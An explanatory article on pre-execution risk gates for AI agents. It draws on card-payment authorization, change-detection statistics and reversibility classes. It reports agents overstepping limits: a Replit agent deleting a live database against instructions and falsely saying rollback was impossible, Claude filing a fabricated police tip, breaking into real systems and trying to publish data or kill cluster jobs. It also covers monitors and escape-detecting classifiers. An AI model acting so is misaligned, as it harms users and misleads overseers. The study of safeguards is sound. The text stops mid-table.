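# Blocking Catastrophic Single Actions by AI Agents with Risk Scores Computed Before Execution

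## How an agent acts and how a card payment is approved

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or a web browser. Each call, including the details the model fills in, is one action. Most actions do little damage when they go wrong, but a few can wipe a live database or publish a secret key, and no later step can fully repair the damage. Some developers therefore add a check, called a gate, after an agent proposes an action and before the action runs. A gate can use a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the action is to do harm.

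Banks and card networks have made similar decisions for decades. When a shopper taps a card, the bank that issued it must approve or decline the payment within moments, without waiting to see whether the card's owner complains next month.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To delete a file, it has to write a request in a fixed format for a separate program to carry out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model decides when to call them.

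Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a test database, a copy that engineers can experiment on without affecting customers' records. The software around the model sends it the developer's message and a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands. The model returns a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, in this case a shell command to list the tables. The software runs the command and sends the output back to the model along with the whole conversation so far. The model generates its next request from this input. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool, usually because it has written its final answer.

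A few rounds in, the agent proposes this:

`psql $DATABASE_URL -c "DELETE FROM orders"`

The first word starts a program that talks to databases. `$DATABASE_URL` stands for an address that the machine's settings supply, and the rest removes every row from the table of orders. The agent takes the address for that of the test database. In fact a colleague changed the setting last week, and it now points to the live one. (The earlier command, the one that listed the tables, went to the live database too. Listing does no harm.)

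No order has disappeared yet, because the surrounding software is still holding the command in memory as text and has not executed it. The gate checks the proposed call at this stage, using the call itself and any other information the operator chooses to provide. If the gate approves the call, the software runs the command. Otherwise, the software sends the model a refusal instead of a result, and the model can look for another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a gate, in which a second model judges a coding agent's riskier calls before they execute.

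The mix-up in the example is ordinary. Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour inside the company includes attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production, or live, database. The company lists honest mistakes among the reasons for dangerous actions, such as when an agent believes a resource exists only for testing but other people share it.

Where a gate can be placed depends on who runs the tool. The developer's own program runs shell commands and most other tools, so the developer can put a gate in front of them. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and a code sandbox, on its own servers. These calls have normally finished by the time the developer's program receives any record of them, so only a gate on Anthropic's side could stop them. A single shell command can also chain several operations together. Claude Code's gate treats the chain as one action,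 which makes sense because the chain runs as a whole and a harmless first half is little evidence about the second.

### The path of a card payment

A Visa or Mastercard payment involves five parties, according to *Payment Cards* (2025), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. They are the cardholder; the merchant; the acquirer, which is the merchant's bank and often works with a processing company; the card network; and the issuer, which is the bank that gave the cardholder the card. American Express and Discover act as both network and issuer.

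The merchant sends the card details to its acquirer, which asks the network which bank issued the card. The network validates the card's security features and forwards the purchase to that bank, the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the purchase, and its response returns through the network and the acquirer to the merchant. This process, called payment authorization, happens while the buyer waits. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) shows it as a loop that begins and ends with the cardholder.

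Several checks happen during that wait. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a summary of a meeting between Mastercard officials and Federal Reserve analysts, lists them: whether the card is valid, whether the account is open and in good standing, and whether it has enough money or credit for the purchase. Anti-fraud controls, which can include a risk score, apply at various points along the route. All of this takes seconds at most. Mastercard's network had an average response time of 130 milliseconds in 2012.

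Money moves only after a payment has been approved. With a credit card, the issuer first places a hold on the amount. The merchant collects its approved payments in a batch and submits them, typically at least once a day. In clearing, the network sorts the batches and sends each issuer the details of its own customers' purchases. In settlement, the network then works out what each bank owes or is due across all its payments and transfers one net sum per bank. The issuer matches the cleared payment to its earlier approval, drops the hold and posts the charge. When a US cardholder enters a PIN, one message covers both authorization and clearing, but settlement is still a separate step. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *How CAS Works* says that the US Treasury's card service has the money the next day.

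A payment can still be reversed after settlement. A cardholder who finds a payment they never made reports it to the issuer, which can start a chargeback. Mastercard then automatically credits the issuer and debits the acquirer. The acquirer may accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, and if the two banks cannot agree, the network rules on the case. The merchant usually bears the loss, because the acquirer takes the money from the merchant's account.

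Disputing a payment takes much longer than authorizing it. According to *How disputes work*, a guide from the online payment processor Stripe, card networks typically give cardholders 120 days from the payment to dispute it, and longer for things like event tickets. The merchant then has one to three weeks to respond, and the issuer usually takes 60 to 75 days to review the evidence. So a cardholder can wait until early May to dispute a payment that the issuer approved in a second in early January, with the final decision coming in July or August.

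Approval does not protect the merchant from a later chargeback. Visa, in its *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024), warns merchants against accepting card details from a customer who does not have the card, because even an authorized sale can be charged back if it turns out to be fraudulent. The merchant may then lose both the money and the goods. A chargeback repays the cardholder by moving the loss to someone else, but it does not recover what was stolen. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, though these include complaints about undelivered or faulty goods as well as fraud.

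The delete command has no equivalent of the hold or the day before settlement. Once the gate allows it, the software runs it, and the model next receives the database's count of deleted rows.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An issuer and a gate each approve or block a case, and it may become clear only later whether the case was harmful. There are four possible outcomes, because the check can stop or allow a case that is either harmful or harmless. The table shows what might happen to 100,000 payments. Its base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent, comes from Stripe's *How we built it*, which puts fraud at around one payment in 1,000. The check's performance is invented for illustration.

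| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Let through | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The columns give the two error rates. The check stops 999 of the 99,900 legitimate payments, a false-positive rate of 1%, and lets through 10 of the 100 fraudulent ones, a miss rate of 10%. Its recall, the share of fraud it catches, is therefore 90%. The top row gives its precision, the share of stopped payments that were fraudulent, which is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

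Most people who hear "catches 90% of fraud and wrongly stops only 1% of good payments" would not guess that eleven of every twelve stops are mistakes. The confusion comes from swapping two probabilities. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), which covers systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, defines the false-positive rate as Pr(A|¬I), the probability of an alarm given that there is no intrusion. A person looking at an alarm wants Pr(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given the alarm. Getting from one to the other takes the base rate. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

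precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. At the table's base rate and recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the stops to be correct.

Statisticians call ignoring b the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson introduced it to computer security in 2000, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test finds every sick person, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) applies the point to commands in which an attacker misuses tools already on the machine, which are similar to an agent's shell calls. The researchers got far more false positives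 than they had expected and attributed the excess to the base rate. Security specialists have had this warning for a long time, but Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate must be.

A check's precision, the share of its stops that are correct, depends on the base rate. Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods*, found that the share of fraud in the real payment data behind the studies they reviewed ranged from 0.004%, at a bank, to 1.84%, at a payment gateway. If both used the check from the table, about 63% of its stops would be correct at the gateway and about 0.4% at the bank. A precision figure therefore means very little without its base rate. The same is true for agents,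 because a gate that judges every file an agent reads faces a much lower base rate than one that judges only deletions.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The check in the table is right for 98,991 of 100,000 payments, or 99.0%, but a check that never stopped a payment would be right for 99.9%.

The alarms are still useful. Before the check, a payment had a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent. After it, the chance is about 8% for stopped payments, some eighty times higher, and about 0.01% for those let through. At 8%, it is reasonable to ask the customer for a second proof of identity rather than turn them away for good.

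The table also weights all mistakes equally. As Wickramanayake and colleagues point out, a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed fraud can empty the card. The difference is greater for the delete command. Wrongly blocking a cleanup of the test database delays the developer by a minute or two, while letting the command run on the live database erases the company's orders.

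### What there is to know about the delete command

The gate has the command's text, and may also have the developer's request and the agent's earlier calls. The developer asked for a tidy-up and the agent looked at the tables, so a deletion is a plausible next step. The same command would be harmless on the test database.

The danger depends on which database answers at `$DATABASE_URL`, and the command doesn't show that. Before anything runs, the gate's software could look up the address and compare it with a list of live systems, if somebody keeps one. It could also count the rows in the table or check whether customers' orders are still coming in. But each lookup takes time, and somebody has to have thought of it beforehand. Other facts are harder to establish. The developer gave the agent authority over the test database only, and even there "tidy" may not have covered emptying a whole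 table. It is also harder to find out whether a recent backup of the orders exists and whether anyone has ever tried to restore from it. The gate has to approve or block the command before it runs, so its decision depends on how much of this it can find out in time.

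## Why a monitor that needs many observations cannot stop a single harmful act

The gate in the example must judge a single command in little time. An operator could instead watch the agent over hundreds of actions, expecting any problem with it to show eventually. People often confuse how much evidence such a monitor needs with whether it decides before or after an action runs.

The number of observations a monitor needs does not determine whether it acts before or after an action runs. A program that reads the database's reply can raise an alarm from a single line reporting 48,000 deleted rows, but the rows are already gone. A monitor that combines evidence from fifty actions can hold the fifty-first before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitoring both before and after execution. Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts what it reads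 into categories, to detect when another model aggressively probes its test environment or tries to escape from it. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of finished evaluations. These found several badly configured test environments, but only after the models had made use of them.

A monitor that checks every action before it runs can still be too slow. If it needs eighteen suspicious actions to reach its threshold, the first seventeen will run.

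### How evidence adds up

The standard way to detect a change from a stream of observations is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It needs two probability distributions: p₀, for observations when all is well, and p₁, for observations after something has gone wrong. Each new observation x gets a score, ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), which is positive if the observation is more typical of trouble and negative if it is more typical of normal running. The test keeps a running total S. In the form that *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives, the update is

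Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)))

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a running total starts at 0 and cannot drop below it. If four actions score −0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and −1.2, the total after each action is 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0. This floor prevents a long harmless record from offsetting later harmful actions. Without it, 5,000 harmless actions would push the total so far down that harmful actions would take a long time to bring it back up.

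The scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of trouble by about 2.7, and half a nat by about 1.65.

A low threshold detects a problem sooner but causes more false alarms. The operator picks γ (gamma), the average number of observations between false alarms, and sets the threshold to match. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) cites a proof that a threshold of h gives an average gap of at least eʰ observations, so h = ln γ is always high enough. For an average of one false alarm per 10,000 observations, this threshold is 9.2 nats.

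Once something has gone wrong, each observation adds D nats on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, the average of ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) over observations drawn from p₁. The total therefore takes roughly this many observations to reach the threshold:

delay ≈ ln γ / D

With γ at 10,000 and half a nat per observation, the delay is 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 observations.

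A more sophisticated test would not do much better than Page's. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, sets out his 1971 theorem that, as γ grows, the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches ln γ divided by the information per observation. Page's test reaches that limit, and later work showed that it is exactly optimal on Lorden's criterion for every γ. An operator who wants a faster alarm has to accept more false alarms or find evidence that carries more information per observation.

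Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of γ. At one false alarm per 100 observations, a hundred times as many as before, the delay falls only by half, to about nine observations. If each observation provides half a nat of evidence, cutting the delay to one observation would require a γ of about 1.6, which means a false alarm on more than half of all normal actions. The formula is reliable only for large γ, so that figure is rough, but nobody would run a monitor with a false alarm rate near that level.

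Better evidence helps much more. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to finding the token (a word or piece of a word) at which a language model starts making things up. The researchers took 33 measurements per token and estimated that the measurements carry about 3.5 nats in total. The shortest possible delay is 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100 tokens, and would be 2.6 tokens with one per 10,000.

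All of these results assume that a problem continues once it starts. After a machine part wears out, every item the machine makes comes from the altered distribution, so evidence keeps accumulating. The agent in the example runs one disastrous command and then goes back to normal-looking actions, such as listing tables and writing up its work. The total rises once and falls back to zero, so a monitor that needs eighteen suspicious actions may never raise an alarm.

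### How strong the evidence from one action must be

The half a nat in that calculation is an average, and a single action can provide far more evidence. A cumulative-sum test raises an alarm immediately if one action's score is high enough. If the sum starts at zero and the threshold is 9.2 nats, the action must be about 10,000 times as likely from an agent that has gone wrong as from one that has not. For example, if agents that have gone wrong produce it once in ten actions, other agents can produce it at most once in 100,000.

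The text of the delete command alone provides far less evidence than this. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent connected to the wrong database empties a whole table once in 100 actions, and an agent connected to the right one does so once in 2,000, since clearing out test tables is ordinary work. The ratio is 20, or 3 nats. If the gate also looks up the address and finds that it belongs to a live system, the ratio changes, because healthy agents might empty a table in a live database only once in a million actions. The ratio is then 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is just enough. Two-thirds of that evidence comes from the lookup and could not have been gathered by watching the agent list tables for longer.

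Earlier odd behaviour reduces the evidence needed from the next action. If the total is already 3 nats, the next action needs only 6.2 more, a ratio of about 500.

Even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 does not make harm likely when harm is very rare. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, multiplying the odds by 10,000 raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

### The argument for deciding beforehand

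The case for a gate rests on three premises:

- The harm is complete once one action has run.
- The agent's behaviour up to that point looks normal.
- Finding the harm later does not undo it.

If all three are true, only a check that runs before the action, using what is known by then, can prevent the harm. Even this check will let a harmful action through if the action and everything around it look innocent in advance.

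A single action can do all the harm, as when an agent empties a table, publishes a key or sends an email, but a lot of serious harm takes many actions. If an agent copies out a customer list page by page, or runs up a cloud bill by starting one server after another, an alarm at the eighteenth step still prevents the rest of the damage. How much harm fits into one action also depends on how the developer designed the tools. The shell lets the agent delete the whole orders table in one action. With a tool that deletes one row per call, the agent would need tens of thousands of actions, and a slow monitor would have plenty of time to catch it.

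The claim that earlier behaviour looks normal is easier to dispute, because harmful acts often need preparation. An intruder has to find a password before using it. In the example, the agent's first command listed the tables of the live database, and someone comparing that list with the expected contents of a test copy might have noticed the mistake at that point. But preparation is good evidence only if harmless tasks rarely involve it. Agents list tables at the start of almost any database job, so the listing provides close to zero nats of evidence. Opening a password file that the task doesn't require provides much more. An agent making an honest mistake may do no unusual preparation, because it believes it is doing its job.

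A stronger objection is that a monitor could pool evidence across many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each act once a minute, and a faulty update affects them all at once. One false alarm per 10,000 actions would mean one every ten minutes, so the operator would want far fewer, perhaps one a week, or one in about ten million actions. That raises the threshold to 16.1 nats. If each action adds half a nat, the monitor needs about 32 actions, which the 1,000 agents produce in two seconds. A pooled monitor can protect nearly all the agents from a fault they share. It cannot protect whoever is harmed in those two seconds. It also cannot help a developer whose colleague changed one setting on one machine, because the other 999 agents add only normal actions to the stream.

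Large-scale pooling can also be slow for practical reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and the company identified only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This thorough search gave Anthropic a good deal of information about how common such break-ins are, but more than six months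 passed between the January break-in and its discovery.

Whether a company can undo the harm after detecting it depends mostly on what the action touched and what copies exist. Even when the harm can't be undone, detection may help the company limit the damage. A company that learns within an hour that its agent has published a key can replace the key, though it cannot take back whatever an attacker copied in the meantime.

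A gate can use an agent's history to judge its next action, so watching the history and judging the action are not opposing approaches. Card fraud research gives some idea of how much the history helps.

### What later payments reveal

A bank checking a new payment for fraud can use the cardholder's past payments but not the future ones. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this limits detection. It used 30 million payments from January to April 2017, supplied by a large payment company, of which 0.0263% were fraudulent.

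Banks often take days to confirm that a card has been compromised. In the study, fewer than 1% of compromised cards were confirmed within an hour of the first fraud, and fewer than 30% within a day. Banks had blocked a large majority within a week to ten days. The delay arises partly because human investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. More than 90% of the cards had at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 78% had two. A second check, run hours after a payment, would therefore often have later payments to examine while there was still time to block the card.

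Later payments can make an earlier one look more or less suspicious. A first purchase in a foreign country looks suspicious, but if the next few come from the same area, the cardholder is probably travelling. Fraudsters tend to use a stolen card several times quickly, so a burst of odd purchases makes the first one look worse.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained neural networks that each saw five payments from a card and scored one of them. One network saw that payment and the four before it, as a check at the time of purchase would. The others received some later payments in place of earlier ones. Every network also received running totals and averages of the card's activity over the previous 24 hours.

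The measure of success is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. The cards are ranked from most to least suspicious, and each cutoff in the ranking gives one point on the curve, with precision and recall calculated as if every card above the cutoff were stopped. Moving the cutoff down the ranking raises recall and usually lowers precision. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

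The researchers also created an "early" version of this measure. It ranks each compromised card by the score of its first fraudulent payment, and each honest card by its most suspicious-looking payment. A network does well only if a card's first fraudulent payment stands out from the most unusual payments honest cardholders make.

| Earlier payments seen | Later payments seen | Score for catching a card's first fraud | Score for ranking single payments |
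|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.349 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.218 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.205 | 0.370 |

Replacing two earlier payments with two later ones raised the score for catching the first fraud from 0.137 to 0.218, an increase of 59%. The score for ranking single payments rose by only 13%. This difference makes sense because all of a card's payments before the first fraud are legitimate, so the telling evidence comes afterwards. One later payment was enough for more than half of the gain. Part of the improvement may also come from network design, since the networks given later payments processed the sequence in both directions, while the one given only earlier payments processed it forwards.

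Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may disappear in practice, because the bank has to wait for the two extra payments, which a thief may be making. They propose the method to supplement the check at the time of purchase, not replace it.

A gate on an agent can't use any of this later evidence, but earlier evidence can partly make up for it. A network given nine earlier payments and no later ones scored 0.368 for ranking single payments, the same as a network given two earlier and two later payments. Even a simple summary of earlier payments helps. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.061 for catching first frauds when it saw only the payment itself, and 0.110 when it also saw the totals and averages from the previous 24 hours.

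The comparison between cardholders and agents is imperfect. A cardholder's habits change slowly, while an agent may tidy a database in the morning and write a web page in the afternoon, so an agent's past is probably a weaker guide to whether its next action is normal. But an agent's history usually includes a written request from the user, while a card's payment record doesn't show what the cardholder meant to buy.

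### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in the form but left the name and contact details blank. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", though the page gave no description of the killer.

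Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They searched the site's records and found the tip marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that it had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

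Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police was a single act, complete as soon as Claude submitted the form. Nothing in the published account suggests that monitoring Claude's earlier behaviour would have helped, since Claude had been assigned to open a random page and think up a task for it. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A check that only enforced the written rules might well have let the tip through.

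However, a gate that read the form before submission would have had very strong evidence. The form contained an eyewitness statement written by a language model and addressed to a police force. It must be extremely rare for a healthy agent testing websites to submit such a statement, so this one action could plausibly have supplied the 9.2 nats on its own.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. This incident did no serious harm because the tip was marked as spam, which was luck from Anthropic's point of view. If an investigator had followed it up, the tip could easily have wasted police time or troubled an innocent person within 81 days.

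The same batch of disclosures includes a case that a slower monitor could have stopped partway through. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form. An alarm after the third or fourth would have prevented most of them. By the time it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents even the first submission but makes the tests less realistic.

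### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the online programming platform Replit. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes without permission. On the ninth day of the project, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

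This case, often cited as proof that agents can do irreversible damage in a moment, supports only part of the argument. The deletion was quick, and a warning afterwards could not have stopped it. But the agent's behaviour had already looked abnormal. By Lemkin's account, it had made unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. A cumulative-sum monitor would probably have raised an alarm days before. Lemkin had noticed the problems without one and carried on, as many people would, because sloppy work is a reason to expect more sloppy work, but not a deleted database in particular. To prevent the loss, somebody would have had to respond to the earlier trouble by removing the agent's access to live data.

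Before the command ran, a gate could have established that the database was live and that the user had forbidden changes. Either fact would have justified stopping to ask, and neither required statistics about the agent's past.

Lemkin restored the database with a rollback, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not reach a live one.

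## What makes one action catastrophic

Lemkin got the database back, so a deletion that people often cite as irreversible was reversible after all. If the rollback had failed, the same command would have destroyed the records for good. How bad an action is depends on four properties:

- Severity is how much harm the action does to each person or system it affects.
- Reversibility is how much of that harm somebody can undo, and at what cost.
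- Reach is how many people or systems the action affects.
- Authority is whether the user permitted the action.

An action is catastrophic if a large loss remains after any realistic repair and nobody entitled to accept that loss agreed to it. Such agreement does not make the loss smaller, but it means the action is not catastrophic. For example, if a company closing an old product asks an agent to delete all the product's data, the agent does its job by deleting it.

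*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a formula that banks use for loan losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's scope. Reversibility enters as a recovery rate, the probability that someone detects the harm (d) times the probability that they can then repair it (m). For an action that has already gone wrong, this gives

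remaining loss = severity × reach × (1 − d × m)

Suppose the delete command removes 48,000 orders, and each costs $20 to reconstruct from emails and bank records. The loss before any recovery is $960,000. With a 90% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance that the backup works, the expected loss is about $270,000. If the backup has only a 30% chance of working, the expected loss is about $700,000. A backup tends to work or fail as a whole, so the actual loss will probably be close to zero or close to the full amount. Attackers make recovery less likely when the most is at stake, because they delete logs and try to do damage faster than anyone can repair it.

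*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently, into six properties: the harm in the action's direct output, its scale, how vulnerable the target is, how many other systems depend on it, whether anyone can review the action first, and reversibility. Direct harm and vulnerability fit under severity, and scale and dependency fit under reach. Prior review is a feature of the system around the action. None of the six covers permission.

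### Why the command's text is not enough

Shang and colleagues changed one property at a time in records of agents at work, keeping the task as similar as they could. In one record, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original and an intensive-care monitor in the altered version. The shutdown command could be identical in both. Agents often fail to adjust to such changes. Across 20 models, removing the chance to review an action beforehand made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe.

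An action's reach can be just as invisible. The command `git push` uploads code to the repository specified in the settings. Uploading to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading to a public one may leak the company's code. Claude Code's gate now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It also checks the state of the repository before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards any work not yet saved to the project's history.

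Whether an action is authorized depends on the conversation. A deletion may be fine after the user says "delete it", but Anthropic instructs its gate to treat "can we fix this?" as a question that doesn't authorize any action.

A command's text still provides some evidence of how dangerous it is. A database command that begins with DELETE is more dangerous on average than one that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data. But *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) warns that a SELECT command is not necessarily read-only, because it can call functions that do more than read.

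Looking up the missing facts helps only if they still hold when the command runs. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data snapshot that an agent has found to be validated and ready for release. Releasing it becomes unsafe if the snapshot then fails a new validation, but is still fine if somebody only updates its audit record. Both events change the version number, so a gate that blocks the release after any version change will also block safe releases.

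### Anthropic's harm scale and incident log

Anthropic has graded Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems on two scales from 0 to 10, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user asked for the action. On the harm scale, a 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

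Scoring authority separately makes sense because it distinguishes an agent's blunders from harm the user requested. But the harm scale combines severity, reversibility and reach in one number, so some cases are hard to score. The scale's example of a 7 is deleting live rows, yet if a tested backup restores every row within minutes, the action has much in common with a 0.

Three actions that the gate blocked inside Anthropic were dangerous for different reasons. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which nobody could have fully undone. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Stopping one process is routine, so the danger came from how many processes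 and jobs Claude would have stopped.

In the last case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. This is less obviously catastrophic, because granting the role destroys nothing by itself. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, therefore includes a separate question about whether an action gives anyone lasting access or new capabilities. The simplest way to cover such cases in the four-part definition is to count everything the new access opens up as part of the action's reach.

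### Hard cases

Sending an email is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most restrictive class, even if the sender can later delete the message. But most emails do no harm, and a gate that treated every irreversible action as catastrophic would block routine messages such as lunch invitations. Whether an email is catastrophic depends on its content and recipients.

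Neither a leaked password nor a leaked customer list can be made secret again, but replacing the password makes the leaked copy useless, while the customer list keeps its value. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer could cancel the token, and only people with access to the cluster could read it. The leak could still have caused serious harm, but its reach was smaller and it was easier to reverse than if the agent had posted the token publicly.

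Reversing a completed bank transfer usually requires the cooperation of the recipient or a bank. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks agents by the kinds of action they can take. By that measure alone, an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval is riskier than a fully autonomous agent that only reads data. The ranking leaves out data theft, which is the main way a read-only agent could do serious harm.

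An agent asked to "clean up old branches", also in Anthropic's log, may have done more than the user authorized. A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic describes the deletion as irreversible, which may be too strong, since a colleague who still had a copy of a branch could upload it again. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Many of the mistakes Claude Code's gate makes are about how far a user's consent extends.

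The definition does not cover damage done through many small deletions. An agent that deletes 48,000 orders one at a time does the same damage as one that deletes them all with a single command, but no individual deletion is catastrophic. To catch this, the gate needs to keep a running total of deletions.

### Estimating reversibility by machine

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must already have permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first, so it cannot undo a disclosure. They sort actions into five classes:

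| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, as the action changes nothing | Reading rows | Act |
| R1 | Writing back a saved state that no outsider saw change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Ask each time |
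| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending content to outsiders | Never act autonomously |

These labels are hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches, and matched the original label for only 75. Where the two differed, Sufi usually rated the tool as less reversible. Some of the differences came from different assumptions about who would see a change and who could repair it.

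Asking the user about every action in R2 or above also produces many questions. In a replay of recorded agent runs, only 119 of 770 successful, harmless runs would have finished without a question. A much simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have left 118 runs without questions.

Even a successful undo can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. The restored file matched the original exactly, so the later edit was lost. In another test, an agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. A tool that merged the file versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line.

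Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, automate the search for an undo. People first write a list of which actions reverse which others. When an agent proposes a change, the program reads the current state of the database and searches the list for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. Each step in that sequence gets a score:

- An exact reversal scores w, a number up to 1 that expresses the list-writer's confidence in the entry.
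- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A partial reversal scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or sends something outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

A sequence whose steps score 1 and 0.855 has an overall score of 0.855. If the agent's plan also includes an email, the score falls to 0. The program refuses any change that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence. It never carries out the undo or fully simulates the result, so a high score means only that, according to the list, an undo should exist.

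Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without the gate. The table shows the change in average task reward, a score for completing the task correctly.

| Agent model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
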